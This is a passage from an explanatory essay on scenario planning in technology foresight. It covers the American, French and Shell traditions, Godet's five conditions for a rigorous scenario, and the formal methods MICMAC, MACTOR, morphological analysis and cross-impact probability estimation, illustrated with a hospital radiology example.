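# Scenario planning and its rigour: Godet's conditions, narrative scenarios and science-fiction prototyping in technology foresight

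## What scenario planning is and how its schools arose

Scenario planning is a way of preparing decisions by describing several possible futures and asking how a choice would fare in each. Companies, armed forces and governments use it for commitments whose success or failure takes many years to become clear, such as a refinery, a power grid or a new technology. It came out of American nuclear strategy and French public planning in the 1950s. It owes most of its fame to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners described a disruption of the oil supply before the embargo of October 1973. Practitioners still disagree about what makes a good scenario.

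### The basic terms

A scenario describes a possible future and the course of events that leads to it from the present. *The current state of scenario development*, a 2007 review by Bishop, Hines and Collins, found more than two dozen definitions of the term. Many practitioners describe only the end state, but the course of events should be included because an outsider can question it. Anyone can assert that a hospital in 2040 employs no radiologists, but it is harder to lay out the steps that led there.

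A scenario set is the small group of scenarios that one planning exercise produces for use together. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* adopts a definition from the foresight researchers Spaniol and Rowland, which requires the scenarios in a set to be "meaningful alternatives to one another". This excludes a common kind of set. Wack (1985), who led Shell's scenario work for much of the 1970s, gives an example in *Scenarios*, his account of that work, in which oil is $20 a barrel in one scenario and $40 in the next. Managers already know that the price could be either, and they learn nothing from such a set about why.

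Forecasting tries to say what will happen, while foresight is organised thinking about several possible futures in order to guide present action. Wack complained that managers come to rely on forecasts, which are often reasonably accurate because tomorrow usually resembles today, and then get caught at the turning points. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

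Scenario planners still predict some things. Wack separated uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, people downstream can expect a flood within days.

Scenarios also differ in direction. Exploratory scenarios work forward from the present to what could happen, while normative scenarios work back from a desired future to find a path to it. Julien, Lamonde and Latouche (1975), in *La méthode des scénarios en prospective*, drew this distinction early and subdivided each type. An exploratory scenario can follow the dominant trends or push them to extremes to mark out the limits of the possible, and a normative scenario can start from a moderate goal or one at the limit of what is achievable.

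### From a decision to a scenario set

Suppose a hospital group must decide how many radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, to train over the next few years, while software reads a growing share of the scans. Scenario planning starts from that decision, because a question as broad as the future of medicine gives the planners no basis for leaving anything out. The decision also sets the time horizon. Training takes years and a career lasts decades, but the group can revise its intake annually, so 2040 is far enough.

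Next the planners list the driving forces, the developments that will shape the outcome whatever the hospital does. These include the ageing of the population, the accuracy and price of the software, and the law on medical liability. Some of this is nearly predetermined, such as the supply of new radiologists, because those who will qualify in the next few years are already in training. Two questions are still open, and their answers would change the decision: whether the law will let software issue a report without a doctor's signature, and whether hospitals will have several suppliers to choose from or only one.

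Two questions with two possible answers each give four combinations. Wack's first trial, at Shell's French company around 1970, combined two uncertainties in this way: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market or keep it as it was. Wack learned that working out each scenario in the detail of a normal plan would have almost quadrupled the work. He also found that combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting advice, so the exercise was useful mainly for the better questions it raised. The two-by-two matrix later became characteristic of the Shell tradition, while French planners tend to ask more questions and use software to sift the combinations.

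The planners then write out each combination as a course of events. In one of the four, a staff shortage leads ministers to license unsupervised software in 2031, hospitals rush to adopt the product with the longest safety record, and by 2036 its maker has bought its last rival and doubled its fees. Colleagues check whether each step could follow from the one before, for example whether the competition authority would have allowed that purchase.

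After that comes the test of strategies, which is the reason for the whole exercise. For the hospital it might look like this:

| Strategy | Software may sign, many suppliers | Software may sign, one supplier | Doctor must sign, many suppliers | Doctor must sign, one supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve training, sign a ten-year software contract | Large savings, but a price above the market | Savings until the contract ends, then no bargaining power | Too few doctors to sign reports | Too few doctors and rising fees |
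| Keep training steady, sign two-year contracts | Some surplus doctors | Can fall back on its own staff | Works well | Fees rise, patients still get results |
| Expand training, buy little software | Heavy overstaffing | Costly but independent | Enough doctors, slow work | Works best |

The middle row shows a robust strategy, which performs acceptably in all four futures, although another strategy does better in some. Finally, the planners name signs to watch, such as the first licence for unsupervised reporting or a merger between two suppliers, so that the group can tell early which future is becoming more likely and change its intake.

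Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023), in *The scenario method*, find much the same four stages in all the main families of method: describing the present, constructing futures, checking their coherence, and studying the consequences. They warn that in the third stage, the search for justification can favour plausible scenarios over original ones. Bishop and colleagues catalogued 23 variations of technique and noticed that most concern how to choose the kernel of a scenario, with very little on how to write the story.

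### Kahn and Berger

The American tradition begins with Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on nuclear strategy for the US military. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), an archival history, traces Kahn's scenarios to his disagreement with RAND's methods. Analysts there used computers to compare thousands of weapons systems under idealised conditions and pick the best. In the mid-1950s, Kahn and a colleague, Irwin Mann, objected that this dealt only with "statistical uncertainty", the random variation that mathematics can handle. "Real uncertainty" came from differing assumptions and objectives, for example over how to weigh civilian against military lives, and no calculation could remove it. Kahn used scenarios to address real uncertainty. Each scenario had to set out, step by step, how a hypothetical situation might come about and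 what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and helped found the Hudson Institute, which began selling futures studies to companies in 1964 for $5,000 to $25,000. IBM and Lockheed were among the first year's clients, and Shell also became one.

Critics soon questioned the coherence of these scenarios. Julien and colleagues in Québec pointed out that Kahn told scenario writers to keep their values out of the work, yet used value-laden labels himself when he divided American politics into a "responsible center" and a "humanist left". They also thought that Kahn relied too much on past trends and paid too little attention to how one event causes the next. They wanted scenario writers to state their values and rules openly, so they preferred normative scenarios, which set out an explicit goal that readers can dispute.

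The French school had started from goals. The philosopher Gaston Berger developed *la prospective* from 1955 until his death in November 1960; the name dates from 1957. In a broadcast quoted in UP' Magazine's *Foresight*, Berger spoke of "a future to be made", in which some broad outlines already exist and much remains open. New technology was an early concern. Berger's circle devoted the whole January 1959 issue of its journal to the general consequences of major new technologies, according to the list of back issues in Futuribles' *Revue Prospective*.

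Godet (2010), in *Future memories*, explains the attitude by distinguishing preactive planners, who prepare for changes that are coming anyway, from proactive planners, who set out to bring about desired changes. Michel Godet, who gave the French school most of its formal tools and set out five conditions for a rigorous scenario, thinks that forecasting and ordinary scenario planning go no further than the preactive approach.

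The French state took up the idea quickly, and the result showed its weakness. The report *Réflexions pour 1985*, published in 1964, pictured France twenty years later to help prepare a national plan. Sudlow argues that the report blended the probable with the desirable, and so pressed citizens to comply with the planners' own technical assumptions. Stating goals does not make a scenario more honest if readers cannot tell which parts are expected and which are only hoped for.

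Surveys usually list a third family of scenario methods alongside the American workshop methods and the French school. Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon originated it, and its users adjust trends to account for the estimated probability and impact of future events.

### What happened at Shell

Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, drew on both the American and French schools. He studied Kahn's methods and, according to the Shell paper *How does Shell do scenarios*, also counted la prospective among the influences on his work. Since 1965 Shell had used a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which planned six years ahead on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Wack moved to the London planning department in 1971 and worked there with Ted Newland, who had pressed for longer-term studies.

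Their first four scenarios, in 1971, gave the directors nothing to act on. For September 1972 the team studied the interests of each oil-producing country and found that none had both large reserves and the ability to spend much more oil money at home. The exporters with the most oil therefore had little reason to pump as much as the West expected to need. The new set had six scenarios in two families. In the first family, supplies were disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The second family assumed, as most managers did, that enough oil would somehow be available, and described what else would have to be true. One scenario in this family, which became the "three miracles" scenario, required very large finds in every region at once, producers willing to run down their reserves for money they could not use, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity.

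By 1973 the planners treated the disruption as certain, with only its date and size unknown. The embargo came that October, and oil prices quadrupled.

### What the Shell story can prove

The popular version of this history includes large claims for scenario planning. In strategy+business, the business journalist Art Kleiner credited it with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil-market collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union.

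Shell's own papers support a weaker claim, at least for 1973. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022), by a former chief economist of the company, reviews the scenario books. In January 1971 the planners did not conceive of a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, and even the highest scenario of January 1973 reached only $6.15. Jefferson recalls giving Shell's chairman a personal guess of $10 to $12, which proved correct. If his memory is right, one well-informed forecast was more accurate on price than the whole set of scenarios. The scenarios had the direction right but the timing wrong by about two years. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022) reports that other oil companies also saw the direction and gave governments similar warnings.

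It is also unclear how much of the success was due to the scenarios themselves. By Wack's account, studies before 1971 had already concluded that the market would turn in the sellers' favour. Kahn had some influence on those studies, but their central finding was a prediction, and what the team was certain of in 1973 was also a prediction. The scenario set added a way to get managers to take the prediction seriously.

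The evidence conflicts on whether it did. Wack admitted that after the 1972 presentations "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Fosbrook calls the link between the scenarios and Shell's strategy or profits questionable, and thinks that business journalism later created much of Wack's reputation. Turnbull, who read Wack's papers, concludes that the work did influence the company. Both could be partly right, because the scenarios could have influenced Shell without making it more profitable. Jefferson connects the same scenario programme to Shell's 1973 purchase of half of a nuclear reactor business, which Shell gave up in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, adds that the company also used scenarios to persuade governments and the public as well as its own managers, which need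 not have improved anyone's decisions.

Even a spotless record at Shell would not show that scenario planning works, because nobody knows what its managers would have done during the 1973 embargo with only the old planning system. The case is famous because it turned out well, and the method's chief architect wrote its best-known account twelve years later. Fosbrook notes that General Electric began scenario work in 1967 and still lost a great deal of market share in the 1980s, but that is equally weak evidence against the method. A fair test would compare many organisations, some using scenarios and some not, on a measure of good decisions that the researchers had fixed beforehand.

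Defending scenario planning by citing a correct prediction is also odd. Wilkinson and Kupers, both former Shell insiders, write in *Harvard Business Review* (2013) that scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future. If so, Shell's prediction of the embargo is the wrong kind of evidence for the method, and its defenders need to explain what else a scenario must do to deserve a decision-maker's trust.

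Schools of scenario planning disagree about what makes a scenario trustworthy. Godet and the French school think trust has to come from explicit conditions and formal methods that others can inspect. The Shell tradition bases it on disciplined conversation that changes how managers see their business. Those who write narrative scenarios or science-fiction prototypes, which are short stories grounded in real research, think that people understand a technology only when they can follow characters who live with it. Researchers on human judgement distrust the detail that others value in these stories, because each addition can make a future seem more likely even though it can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true.

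## Godet's case for rigour and his five conditions

Michel Godet began as a forecaster. In 1971 he joined the French Atomic Energy Commission as an econometrician and modelled the country's long-term energy needs. Godet recalls that he soon saw a crisis in forecasting, because models limited to measurable quantities left out the parties' aims and the balance of power between them. He turned to la prospective and developed methods for it, first at the consultancy SEMA and then at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers in Paris. He came to regard every prediction as an imposture but still believed in formal methods.

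In *La caja de herramientas de la prospectiva estratégica*, a Spanish-language handbook of these methods, Godet, Monti and colleagues (2000) complain that people use the word "scenario" for any set of hypotheses. In Godet's usage, a hypothesis is one possible answer to a key question about the future, and a scenario combines one hypothesis per question. In the hospital example, "software may sign reports" and "only one supplier is left" are two hypotheses, and anyone can join them and call the result a scenario. They argue that the name adds no credibility, however attractive the analysis. Julien and colleagues had already written in 1975 that scenarios are not all equally valid or equally useful to a decision-maker. For Godet, a scenario is credible and useful only if it meets five conditions at once: relevance, coherence, likelihood, importance and transparency.

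### What each condition excludes

Godet and colleagues name the conditions more often than they define them. They come closest to defining them when they describe progress in method as more relevant questions, fewer inconsistencies in reasoning, and a better sense of how likely and how important a conjecture is. On that reading, relevance applies to the questions, coherence to the reasoning, and likelihood and importance to the answers.

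Relevance requires scenarios to address the right question. Godet's favourite example is a company that justifies its investments by the need to reach a critical size for world competition. Small, profitable firms exist in every sector, so he thinks the company should ask how to make money at its present size, and the answer may be to shrink for a while. Scenarios about which merger would bring enough scale would fail this condition even if every detail were sound. A scenario about robot surgeons would also fail if the hospital group has to decide how many radiologists to train.

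A coherent scenario contains no contradictions. If the law in a 2040 scenario still requires a doctor's signature on every report, hospitals in that scenario cannot have dismissed all their radiologists. Contradictions between fields are harder to see. McBain (2019) points out that scenarios combining social, economic and environmental change need a wider range of expertise to keep their assumptions consistent. An economist might accept a growth rate that a hydrologist would know the available water could not support.

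Godet's condition of likelihood excludes scenarios that are coherent but very hard to believe. Shell's "three miracles" scenario of 1972 was consistent, but the company's planners thought it close to impossible. It fails Godet's condition, yet it was arguably among the most useful scenarios Shell produced. Godet could reply that it exposed a bad forecast and that nobody was meant to plan for it. Even so, it seems too strong to say that scenarios in general are useful only if they are likely.

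The importance condition excludes scenarios that would make little difference if they came true. Suppose the number of software suppliers falls from six to five. This scenario is relevant to the hospital's question, coherent and quite likely, but the group would train the same number of radiologists either way.

Transparency means that readers can trace how a conclusion was reached. If a report puts the chance of a monopoly by 2036 at 62% but does not show the hospital who made the estimate or on what basis, it fails this condition even if the figure is right.

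### Likely or merely plausible

The French word for the third condition, *vraisemblance*, means roughly "seeming true". Translators translate it as both "likelihood" and "plausibility". Likelihood is a matter of degree and requires a good chance of happening, whereas a plausible scenario only has to be possible.

The difference matters because a scenario combines several hypotheses. If a scenario joins five independent hypotheses, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Requiring every scenario to be more likely than not would therefore exclude this one, even though each hypothesis is likely to be right, while requiring it to be plausible would allow it, along with a great many others.

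The handbook uses both meanings. Its explanation of how to build scenarios calls the possible answers to each question *verosímiles*, the Spanish counterpart of the French term, but the diagram beside it labels them "probable". The method also uses both. A group first lists answers that could come true, then asks experts to put probabilities on the combinations, and usually keeps the more probable ones. Godet argues that groups choose badly without this second step. In one exercise on the French steel industry, the six scenarios that had seemed sensible covered only 40% of the total probability.

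Godet and colleagues also agree with those who refuse to calculate probabilities that a group must not discard a scenario just because it is less probable, if it would have a major impact or cause a major break. Importance therefore has to be judged separately from likelihood. Godet cites the historian Pierre Chaunu, who regarded the First World War as the most improbable of scenarios. A planner in 1913 who kept only the most likely scenarios would have discarded the most important one.

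That concession helps to settle the meaning of the third condition, *vraisemblance*. If it required high probability, no improbable scenario could meet all five conditions, and Godet would have to reject the scenarios he wants to protect. The list is consistent only if *vraisemblance* means plausibility and probability is used afterwards to rank the scenarios that pass. The handbook does not state this, and a reader who takes "likelihood" to mean probability will apply a much stricter test.

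### Transparency and adoption

For Godet, transparency depends largely on clear writing. He and his colleagues cite the French maxim that people state clearly what they have thought out well, and they apply it to everything from the choice of problem and methods to the conclusions. They find most scenarios tedious to read, because the reasoning is hard to follow or the prose is so poor that the reader gives up. Many scenarios still keep some credibility, they argue, because readers give them the benefit of the doubt, as if they felt guilty about not finishing.

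The deeper reason is what Godet calls *appropriation*, the process by which the people who must act make the reasoning their own. He thinks anticipation leads to action only through this step. He pictures anticipation as the blue of cold reason and appropriation as the yellow of warm feeling, which mix to give the green of action. In regional planning he therefore cares less about the final report than about the process behind it, and he advises regions never to hand over all the thinking to an outsider. A group may even reject a consultant who is too obviously a specialist in method.

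Godet's model case is the agricultural division of the chemical company BASF. In the mid-1990s it invited the cooperatives and merchants that distributed its products in France to work out a common future. The distributors' managers did the thinking, and BASF censored neither the discussion nor what the cooperatives later passed on to their boards and staff. Godet argues that as many people as possible should take part in exploring the future, but that only a few directors should choose the strategy, because it has to stay confidential.

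McBain asks for transparency for a different reason. She wants scenario writers to document their reasoning and assumptions so that critics can find bias and users know when to adapt a scenario or leave it alone. A long technical annex would serve her purpose but defeat Godet's. A clear brochure might win over the staff without giving critics any reasoning to examine.

Godet gives an example in another context that shows why readability is not enough. The American report *Global 2000* opened with a warning about a more polluted and more crowded world "if current trends continue". Its author, Gerald Barney, revealed in a 1982 interview that this sentence had been censored and that the alternative wording had "policies" in place of "trends". Both versions are equally easy to read, but "trends" makes the outcome seem inevitable, while "policies" makes governments responsible for it. Only someone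 who knew the history of the text could see that the change had hidden this responsibility.

### The charge against intuition

Godet drew up his conditions to counter a practice he saw spreading, above all in the United States. He and his colleagues describe a retreat from rationality, and from formal methods in particular, towards methods based mainly on intuition, whose commercial success does not excuse their errors. Their example is Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner who co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network and published *The Art of the Long View* in 1991. They accept that his philosophy and sequence of steps are very close to their own, but object that he lacks a technique. They write that only a mind as brilliant as Schwartz's can practise this art without one, and that nobody else can learn or reproduce a technique that is absent.

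This charge concerns reproducibility and does not show that Schwartz's clients made worse decisions than Godet's. Formal tools are also only partly reproducible, since two groups that used the same software but asked different experts would produce different scenarios. The best argument for Godet's side is probably that these groups could compare their experts' answers line by line and see where they differed, while two groups that had only talked for three days could not.

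He adds that the profession has forgotten its past. He reports that too many practitioners look astonished at the mention of morphological analysis, which lists the possible answers to each key question and examines their combinations, or at the idea of giving scenarios probabilities. In the United States, Bishop and colleagues make a similar complaint. They consider the two-by-two matrix that Schwartz popularised an excellent technique, but regret that it has become so dominant that most practitioners do not know there are others.

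Ten years after the handbook, Godet was harsher, criticising "scenario entertainment", in which the excitement of communicating as a group crowds out sharp debate and deeper enquiry. He suspects that the American defeat in Vietnam, despite extensive operational research and systems analysis, helped to discredit rational methods in the United States, though he offers this only as an impression. In the same article he praises scenario building as an excellent instrument of participatory management, so he is objecting to meetings that produce good feeling without that debate and enquiry.

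### The charge against fiction

Godet wants scenarios that people will read to the end, but he and his colleagues warn that an attractive and moving text can seduce readers whatever the quality of its content. They give Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* as an example and class it with Orwell's *1984* as fiction, which they consider an honourable and even exciting genre that rarely produces relevant, coherent or likely scenarios.

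Toffler's *Future Shock* is an odd choice because it is social commentary with no plot, and he offered it as a description of what rapid change was doing to people. If it belongs with the novels, Godet is objecting to anything that persuades through pleasure or anxiety before the reader has checked the content, with or without invented characters. Godet also does not test *1984* against each of his conditions. Its world is arguably quite coherent, and its relevance depends on who is reading it and for what decision. His warning that good writing can win unearned belief is reasonable, but he would need more than two titles to show that fiction usually fails the other conditions.

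### Too many scenarios

Godet believes that since the early 1990s futurists "have overdone scenarios and underdone projects", and he accepts part of the blame because he helped to spread the methods. Godet and Roubelat (1996) had already discussed the misuse of scenarios in *Creating the Future*, and Durance and Godet (2010) returned to the subject in *Scenario building*.

Godet objects that scenario work starts by asking what can happen, which leads a group to spend its time on the outside world and to reinvent what earlier studies had found. He wants two questions to come first: who are we, and what is our project? In his view, an organisation's development depends mainly on what is inside it, so a group that has no project of its own gets little from scenarios. A scenario could therefore meet all five conditions and still be a waste of time. According to the handbook, good foresight does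 not need complete and detailed scenarios, and a scenario has value only through its consequences for action.

Godet is almost as critical of how people use his tools. Structural analysis, which ranks variables by their influence on one another, had become so popular by 2000 that its promoters were almost worried. Godet and colleagues report that people often apply it mechanically instead of thinking. They estimate that a tool takes almost twenty years to spread, and longer before people use it properly. They recommend that every manual also include what to avoid.

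Godet describes two opposite errors in the use of foresight tools. In "the dream of the nail", someone faces a nail and does not know that hammers exist, like a practitioner who has never heard of morphological analysis. In "the danger of the hammer", someone who owns a hammer treats every problem as a nail. He admits that his position is paradoxical, since he distributes tools and then spends much of his time dissuading beginners from using them badly. He also denies that the tools resemble an engineer's calculations of a material's strength. They help a group ask better questions and catch contradictions, but they cannot guarantee a good idea.

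### Time limits and the Axa exercise

Godet and colleagues say it is not unusual for the full method to take 12 to 18 months, plus several months to form a team. Interfutures, a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took three years from 1976, and its leaders still said they had run out of time to make full use of their scenarios. Most working groups have to report within a year, and some directors want an answer in weeks. A long study also risks losing the person who started it, and few studies survive that loss. The handbook therefore advises groups to finish within a year or to plan for interim results.

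It also limits the number of key hypotheses to four, five or six. With two possible answers to each question, five questions give 32 combinations and six give 64, and beyond that people lose track. Godet thinks the method of SRI, an American research institute, goes too far in the other direction by using two questions and four scenarios. As a rule of thumb, he says about ten of the 32 combinations cover 80% of the probability, but more than half are needed when uncertainty is high. Four scenarios would therefore usually leave out a large part of the probability. This objection applies only if a scenario set is meant to cover what is probable, which is not the aim of planners who want four contrasting futures to debate.

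The insurer Axa France tried a shortened process in 1994. The group had grown quickly by acquisition, and its subsidiaries were largely independent. Its previous plan had dealt with internal reorganisation and included no specific study of the outside world. It needed a plan for 1996 to 2000 and chose 2005 as the horizon for its scenarios. A specialist department working alone would have left out many of the managers who had to carry out the plan, so Axa aimed to involve the managing directors in about six working meetings.

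They began in mid-March 1994 with a seminar at which they learned the methods, ranked the factors of change and identified the most important parts of Axa's environment. Small groups wrote scenarios for each broad area between April and June, and then combined them into an overall framework. A survey on the future of French insurance ran from July to September. In October the group assigned probabilities to the scenarios, and in November it chose one main scenario and a list of alternative hypotheses. The subsidiaries received these in January 1995 and wrote their own plans by June, and the group allocated resources in the last quarter of the year.

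To save time, the organisers left out two of the school's main methods, structural analysis and the formal study of the actors' strategies. They relied on the seminar, morphological analysis and a program that computes probabilities from experts' answers. Godet and colleagues claim that this was enough to secure relevance, coherence and likelihood, and that adoption by the managers secured transparency. They don't mention importance, which may be accidental but fits a process that ended with a single main scenario chosen after a ranking by probability. An improbable future with grave consequences could be kept only as one of the alternative hypotheses.

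The case shows that busy executives can get through a version of the method in nine months, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so improved their planning. Régine Monti co-wrote both the handbook and the original article on the exercise, and the handbook offers no comparison with how Axa would have planned otherwise. Axa merged with its rival UAP within the period of the new plan. The handbook says only that the exercise came before the merger, not whether any of the scenarios had allowed for it.

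### Who judges, and by what threshold

Godet does not say who should decide whether a scenario meets the five conditions. The managers who commissioned the work are the obvious judges of relevance, but they are also the people most likely to share the conventional ideas he wants to challenge. He also regards a strong consensus among experts as a reason for suspicion, though he admits that this suspicion does not help anyone recognise which minority view is correct.

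Likelihood is harder still to establish, because there are no statistics on the future. Godet and colleagues note that a group can only collect opinions and turn them into subjective probabilities. They compare this with gambling in a casino, where it takes a whole series of plays to tell whether someone bets well. A company that does one scenario exercise in ten years will never have such a series. Godet and colleagues also argue that an expert's view is worth having if it is typical of some group of actors, because those actors will act on it whether it is right or wrong. This is a good reason to ask a trade unionist or a regulator what they expect, but not to treat their answers as a measure of what will happen.

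The conditions have no thresholds either. Godet gives no minimum probability below which a scenario stops being *vraisemblable*, and no measure of how large an impact makes up for a low probability. The 80% figure applies to the whole scenario set, but the conditions apply to one scenario at a time, so a set of four near-duplicates could pass. Later authors have drawn up checklists that try to judge the set as well. Two competent teams could apply all five conditions to the hospital's future in good faith and keep different scenarios. If both met the transparency condition, an outsider could at least find the judgement on which they differed.

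## How the formal methods compute scenarios

In the French school's formal methods, a group records such judgements one at a time by answering a long series of small questions, and software works out what the answers imply together. A study of the commercial prospects of EDF, the French electricity company, up to 2010 used all four main methods. According to Godet and colleagues, the analysts ranked 49 variables by influence and reduced them to six key questions, on matters such as energy consumption and the rules for concessions. They combined the possible answers and used experts' opinions to find the most probable combinations. At the same time, they studied possible alliances and conflicts among about twenty actors.

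### Ranking variables by influence

Structural analysis begins with a list of variables, inside or outside the organisation, that might affect the question. The group agrees on a definition of each variable, then takes them two at a time and asks whether a change in one would directly change the other. In *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, Arcade, Godet and colleagues advise against listing more than 80 variables. Even 70 variables produce 70 × 69 = 4,830 questions, which take about a dozen people two or three days to answer. They typically find a direct influence in about one case in five.

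The group must record only direct influences. If a new liability law would change radiologists' workload only by changing how much hospitals use the software, the group records that the law affects use and that use affects workload, but not that the law affects workload. It must also not record a link between two variables that move together only because a third drives both.

Suppose the hospital group had just five variables. It decides that the liability law (A) affects how widely hospitals use the software (B). Wider use affects the software's accuracy (C), because its makers learn from the scans. Wider use also affects radiologists' workload (D) and the cost of a report (E). Accuracy affects workload and cost too, because someone has to correct the software's errors. In the matrix, a 1 means that the row variable directly influences the column variable.

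| | A | B | C | D | E | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: liability law | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B: use of software | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C: accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D: workload | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: cost of a report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | |

The row sum measures a variable's direct influence, and the column sum measures its dependence on the others. Use of the software ranks first with 3, and the law ranks third with 1.

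MICMAC, which Godet and J.-C. Duperrin developed at the French Atomic Energy Commission between 1972 and 1974, adds indirect influence by multiplying the matrix by itself. If M is the matrix, the entry in row i and column j of its square is

(M²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ mᵢₖ mₖⱼ

Each term in the sum equals 1 only if i influences k and k influences j, so the sum counts the two-step routes from i to j. The law has three such routes, through use of the software to accuracy, workload and cost. Use of the software has two, through accuracy to workload and cost, and accuracy has none. The row sums of the squared matrix are therefore 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. This moves the law above use of the software in the ranking, whereas a planner who looked only at direct influence might have overlooked the law.

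Higher powers of the matrix count longer routes. In this example the fourth power contains only zeros, because no route is longer than three steps. Real matrices contain loops, so their routes can continue indefinitely. According to SEMA's *Prospective et aide à la décision* (2009), a brochure from Godet's former consultancy, the analyst keeps raising the power until the order of the variables stops changing, usually at the eighth or ninth power, and takes that order as the MICMAC ranking.

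The analyst then plots each variable by its influence and its dependence. Variables with high influence and low dependence are possible levers. Those that score high on both are unstable, because any attempt to change them sets off reactions that affect them in turn. In SEMA's study of offshore oil, which began with about a hundred variables, the technical ones were very influential but also depended heavily on outside conditions, especially politics. SEMA concluded that the industry should prepare to respond to demand and could not create it with new equipment, as some Norwegian shipowners had hoped to do with a fleet of drilling platforms.

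SEMA's showpiece is a 1972 study of nuclear energy in France, with 51 variables. The brochure compares the direct and the MICMAC rank of four of them:

| Variable | Direct rank | MICMAC rank |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to external effects | 5 | 1 |
| Finding sites for power stations | 32 | 10 |
| Accidental nuclear disaster | 26 | 15 |
| Revolutionary invention | 10 | 29 |

SEMA links the first of these to public psychology and says the analysis gave early warning of the controversy that slowed EDF's nuclear programme after 1975. The group had already ranked that variable fifth out of 51 before any multiplication, so the calculation added little. The siting problem's rise from 32nd is more impressive, since few people would have picked out a variable ranked that low. But the brochure appeared after the controversy had begun, and it does not give the new ranks of the other 47 variables,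 some of which may have risen as far for no good reason.

The arithmetic also warrants caution. The matrix records that one variable affects another but not whether the effect is positive or negative, so the method adds routes with opposite effects when they should cancel out. The eighth power counts only routes of exactly eight steps, and counts each in full, although many real influences would fade long before the eighth step.

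Arcade and colleagues also describe how to draw the structure by hand. The group takes out every variable that no other variable influences, puts these at the top of the page, and repeats this with the remaining variables, working down the page. For the hospital this gives the law, then use, then accuracy, then workload and cost side by side. If some variables form a loop, the group merges them into one. The drawing doesn't show how much each variable matters, but anyone in the room can check it.

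### Actors and their objectives

MACTOR, which Godet added in the late 1980s, analyses the 10 to 20 people or organisations that control the key variables. The group scores each actor's position on each objective as +1 for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for neutrality. If the health ministry and a software company both want software to sign reports and the radiologists' union opposes this, the first two converge on that objective and the union diverges from both. The program counts the convergences and divergences for every pair of actors. It then weights them by how much each actor cares about the objective and how much power it has over the others, directly or through a third party, so an actor with twice the power counts double. Godet and colleagues allow two to five months for this work. They admit that actors hide their strategies and often act inconsistently with their own aims, although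 the method assumes consistency. They also warn that the program turns two tables of input into many pages of results, which makes it easy to forget that everything depends on those two tables. In the offshore study, SEMA used an earlier, hand-drawn analysis of this kind and said that the multinational oil companies might disappear because they were in conflict with two groups of states that had strong means of pressure, but the large companies survived.

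### Counting combinations and removing some

Once the group has its key questions, it needs to count the futures they allow. In morphological analysis, which Fritz Zwicky formalised in the United States during the Second World War, the group does this by multiplying the number of possible states for each component of the problem. Godet and colleagues give an example with seven components, six with three states and one with four, which makes 3⁶ × 4 = 2,916 scenarios.

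2,916 scenarios are too many to read, so the group looks for states that cannot occur together. If one state of a three-state component cannot occur with one state of another three-state component, excluding that pair removes a ninth of the scenarios, or 324 in this example. A short list of exclusions can therefore make the number manageable, but one mistaken exclusion removes hundreds of scenarios that nobody has examined individually.

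In the late 1980s, the French defence procurement agency commissioned a study of the weapon that a soldier might carry in 2010. The analysts ranked 56 variables with MICMAC and kept about fifteen. Nine were components of the weapon, such as the type of projectile, the sighting system and the source of energy, and six were criteria for judging it, such as cost and effect on people. Combining the possible states of the nine components gave 15,552 theoretical weapons. The analysts cut these to about 50 and then to about 20, which they thought worth a detailed technical and economic study. Ten years later, a working prototype of one of them appeared in public.

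The analysts made the cuts with two programs. Morphol applied their exclusions and preferences, and Multipol scored the options on the criteria under several sets of weights, such as one that put cost first, to show which options did well whatever the priorities. The study therefore removed weapons that nobody wanted as well as weapons that could not work. This is reasonable in design, but a scenario team should not rule out futures it dislikes, because disliking a future does not make it less possible. The prototype shows that engineers could build at least one weapon on the shortlist, but not that the 15,500 or so rejected combinations were worse.

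Morphological analysis is also the quickest of these tools. In 1998, a French association of maize growers had only four or five working days for its study, and used the method both to build scenarios and to organise its possible responses to them. The main weakness of the method is that its results depend on which components are chosen at the start. If the hospital group never lists foreign teleradiology, where doctors abroad read the scans, no combination will include it.

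### Turning opinions into probabilities

SMIC-Prob-Expert, the school's method for attaching probabilities to scenarios, is a form of cross-impact analysis, which examines how the occurrence of one event changes the chances of others. The method reduces the future to a few hypotheses, each of which will either come true or not by a given date. With n hypotheses there are 2ⁿ combinations, so six hypotheses produce 64, and few people could estimate that many probabilities directly. Experts instead estimate the probability of each hypothesis on its own. Then, taking the other hypotheses one at a time, they estimate its probability if the other comes true and if the other does not. Six hypotheses require 6 + 30 + 30 = 66 estimates.

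These answers nearly always contradict one another. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that software will be allowed to sign reports in 2036 and a 50% chance that only one supplier will be left. The expert also puts the chance of a single supplier at 80% if software is allowed to sign and 30% if it isn't. Together, these estimates imply that the overall chance of a single supplier is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%, which contradicts the expert's estimate of 50%.

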